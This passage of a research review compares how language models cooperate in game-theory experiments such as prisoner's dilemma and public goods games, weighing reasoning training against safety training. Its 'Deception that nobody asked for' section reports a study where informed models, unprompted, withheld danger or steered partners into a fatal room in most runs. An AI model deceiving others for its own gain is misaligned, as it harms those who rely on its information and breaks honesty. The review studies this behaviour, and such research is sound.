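The number of rounds probably explains much of the gap. In its repeated games, CoopEval still instructed models to maximize their own points but added an 80% chance of another round, and average payoffs rose from 7% to 59%. The instruction alone therefore did not prevent cooperation.

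Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of Affonso's announced last rounds, when nobody could retaliate. It may have done so because it was given no goal, or because the players had already played nine rounds together. An experimenter could separate these explanations by running single and repeated games, each with and without a stated goal.

### Whether reasoning sets the level

Training in long step-by-step reasoning, rather than safety training, might determine how much a model cooperates. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea. In its experiment, seven copies of a model played a 15-round public goods game. Each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Only one group let its members pay to reward or punish each other. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. When all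 seven copies joined the same group, a contributor got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it gave.

The researchers counted a player as a free-rider in any round where it gave 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview were free-riders 69% and 51% of the time, respectively. The four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, never were.

But another reasoning model in the same study, o3-mini, free-rode only 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting and never at its medium one. It usually gave about half its tokens each round. At its high setting it free-rode 30% of the time, although that result, like o1-preview's, comes from a single run. So not all the reasoning models free-rode, and those that did also differed from the conventional models in ways other than reasoning.

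Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in this game, giving 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, yet it cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's study. It may have been more cooperative here because it played only with copies of itself, or because it could earn rewards from them. Researchers who used only one of these games would conclude that this safety-tuned model usually cooperates or usually defects, depending on which game they chose.

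Switching reasoning on and off in one model is a better test of reasoning's effect than comparing different models. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended reasoning and 39.8% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without. In CoopEval's repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash earned 63% of the cooperative gain with reasoning and 65% without.

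These small differences don't rule out a larger effect of reasoning. Affonso's models could write out their thoughts before choosing even when extended reasoning was off. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prisoner's dilemma, the large change came when Llama-3-70B went from one-word answers to writing out its steps. Tewolde and colleagues stopped one version of Gemini from explaining itself, and it still defected in single rounds. However, turning reasoning off doesn't undo any reasoning training a model may already have had. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers train all recent models on written reasoning, which could be why the non-reasoning models they tested also defected.

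*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared how models respond to their partners, rather than relying on average scores. It tested small open models with ordinary instruction training, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B. One measure was how much less often a model cooperates after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. The instruction-tuned models often failed to retaliate, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance. The reasoning models tended to take the immediate payoff and let cooperation break down. But several of them began to cooperate conditionally when a brief reminder told them only to maximize their own total payoff over all rounds, so their earlier defection was not a fixed trait.

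But passive compliance is sometimes the best strategy. Some of the programmed opponents in SODE were extortioners, which take the larger share of the gains but cooperate just often enough that cooperating with them is still worthwhile. Over a long game, a player who cannot change an extortioner's strategy scores highest by always cooperating with it. People often refuse and accept a lower score. A model that gives in may be too compliant, or it may be better than most people at maximizing its score.

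The models in SODE come from different families, so the contrast between the two groups could reflect differences in pretraining, size or safety training. Attributing it to reasoning would require comparing two models that differ only in their reasoning training.

### Deception that nobody asked for

Cooperation rates also don't measure what agents tell one another. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) placed four different models in a game with three food rooms and a "death room". Only one agent knew which room was which, and it had no instruction to deceive. An agent alone in a food room scored 2 points, two sharing a food room scored 1 each, three or more scored nothing, and an agent in the death room lost 1.

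If the informed agent warns everyone and the four spread out as well as they can, two of them eat alone and two share. That gives the group 6 points, or 1.5 each on average. If the informed agent instead lets one of the others walk into the death room, the remaining three can each eat alone. The informed agent gains half a point on average, and the victim loses 2.5.

A panel of three AI judges labelled the agents' messages, and fixed rules turned the labels into a verdict on each of the 392 runs. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of the runs. The rate varied by model, from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

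These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent about the danger. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew or went along with a plan that put someone else in the death room. Very few runs were classified as false statements about a room or insincere offers to take the death room. The two Claude models usually did more than stay silent. Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, and Fable 5 did so in 82%.

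When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew the location, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. These models may have been responding to the risk of exposure, or the announcement may have made the information seem like something to share. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model, which counts against the idea that the others had simply underestimated the harm.

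Which company developed a model again explains little of the variation. Deception ranged from 59% to 100% among the Claude models and from 6% to 90% among the GPT models. In Affonso's study, the most cooperative models were from earlier generations of Claude, and the least cooperative was a GPT model. A developer whose models do well in the prisoner's dilemma may have others that do badly when one agent holds information the rest need.

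### Comparing a model with its own relatives

Differences this large can reverse the result of a careless comparison. Suppose that removing safety training lowers any model's cooperation by 10 points. Ministral 14B cooperated 37.5% of the time in Affonso's study, so its altered copy would cooperate 27.5% of the time. A researcher who compared that copy with the unaltered LLaMA 3.3 70B, at 19.9%, would conclude that removing safety training had raised cooperation by about 8 points:

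27.5 − 19.9 = (37.5 − 19.9) − 10 = 7.6

The 17.6-point gap between the two originals hides the effect and changes its sign.

Testing many unrelated models would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. The cooperation rates of Affonso's models have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so a researcher would need 32 uncensored and 32 safety-tuned models to bring the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average rates down to 5 points. The result would still be misleading if the uncensored models tended to be smaller or older.

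Comparing versions from the same lineage avoids the problem, provided they start from the same pretrained weights and share all later training except the part under study. A shared brand name is not enough, since Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36% against the same programmed opponents. Liu and colleagues' model families meet the requirement for testing post-training as a whole, and the ablation experiment outlined earlier would meet it for testing refusal.

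Casey and colleagues made one comparison of this type, although they tried to make the model more honest instead of removing its safety training. They put Qwen3.6-27B in the informed role, with three copies of Gemma 4 31B as its partners. Steering the model along a direction linked to honesty reduced deception to 0%, and fine-tuning it for honesty reduced deception to 6%. Nothing else changed, including the starting weights and the partners, so the researchers could attribute any difference from the untreated model to the steering or fine-tuning.

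Even a same-lineage comparison can miss a loss of cooperation if the original model rarely cooperates. GPT-5 Nano cooperates so rarely that removing its safety training could lower its cooperation rate by at most 1.5 points. Most of the models in CoopEval would have the same problem in a single-round game, but not in a repeated one. To detect a loss, researchers therefore need a model that cooperates fairly often in the chosen game before it is altered.
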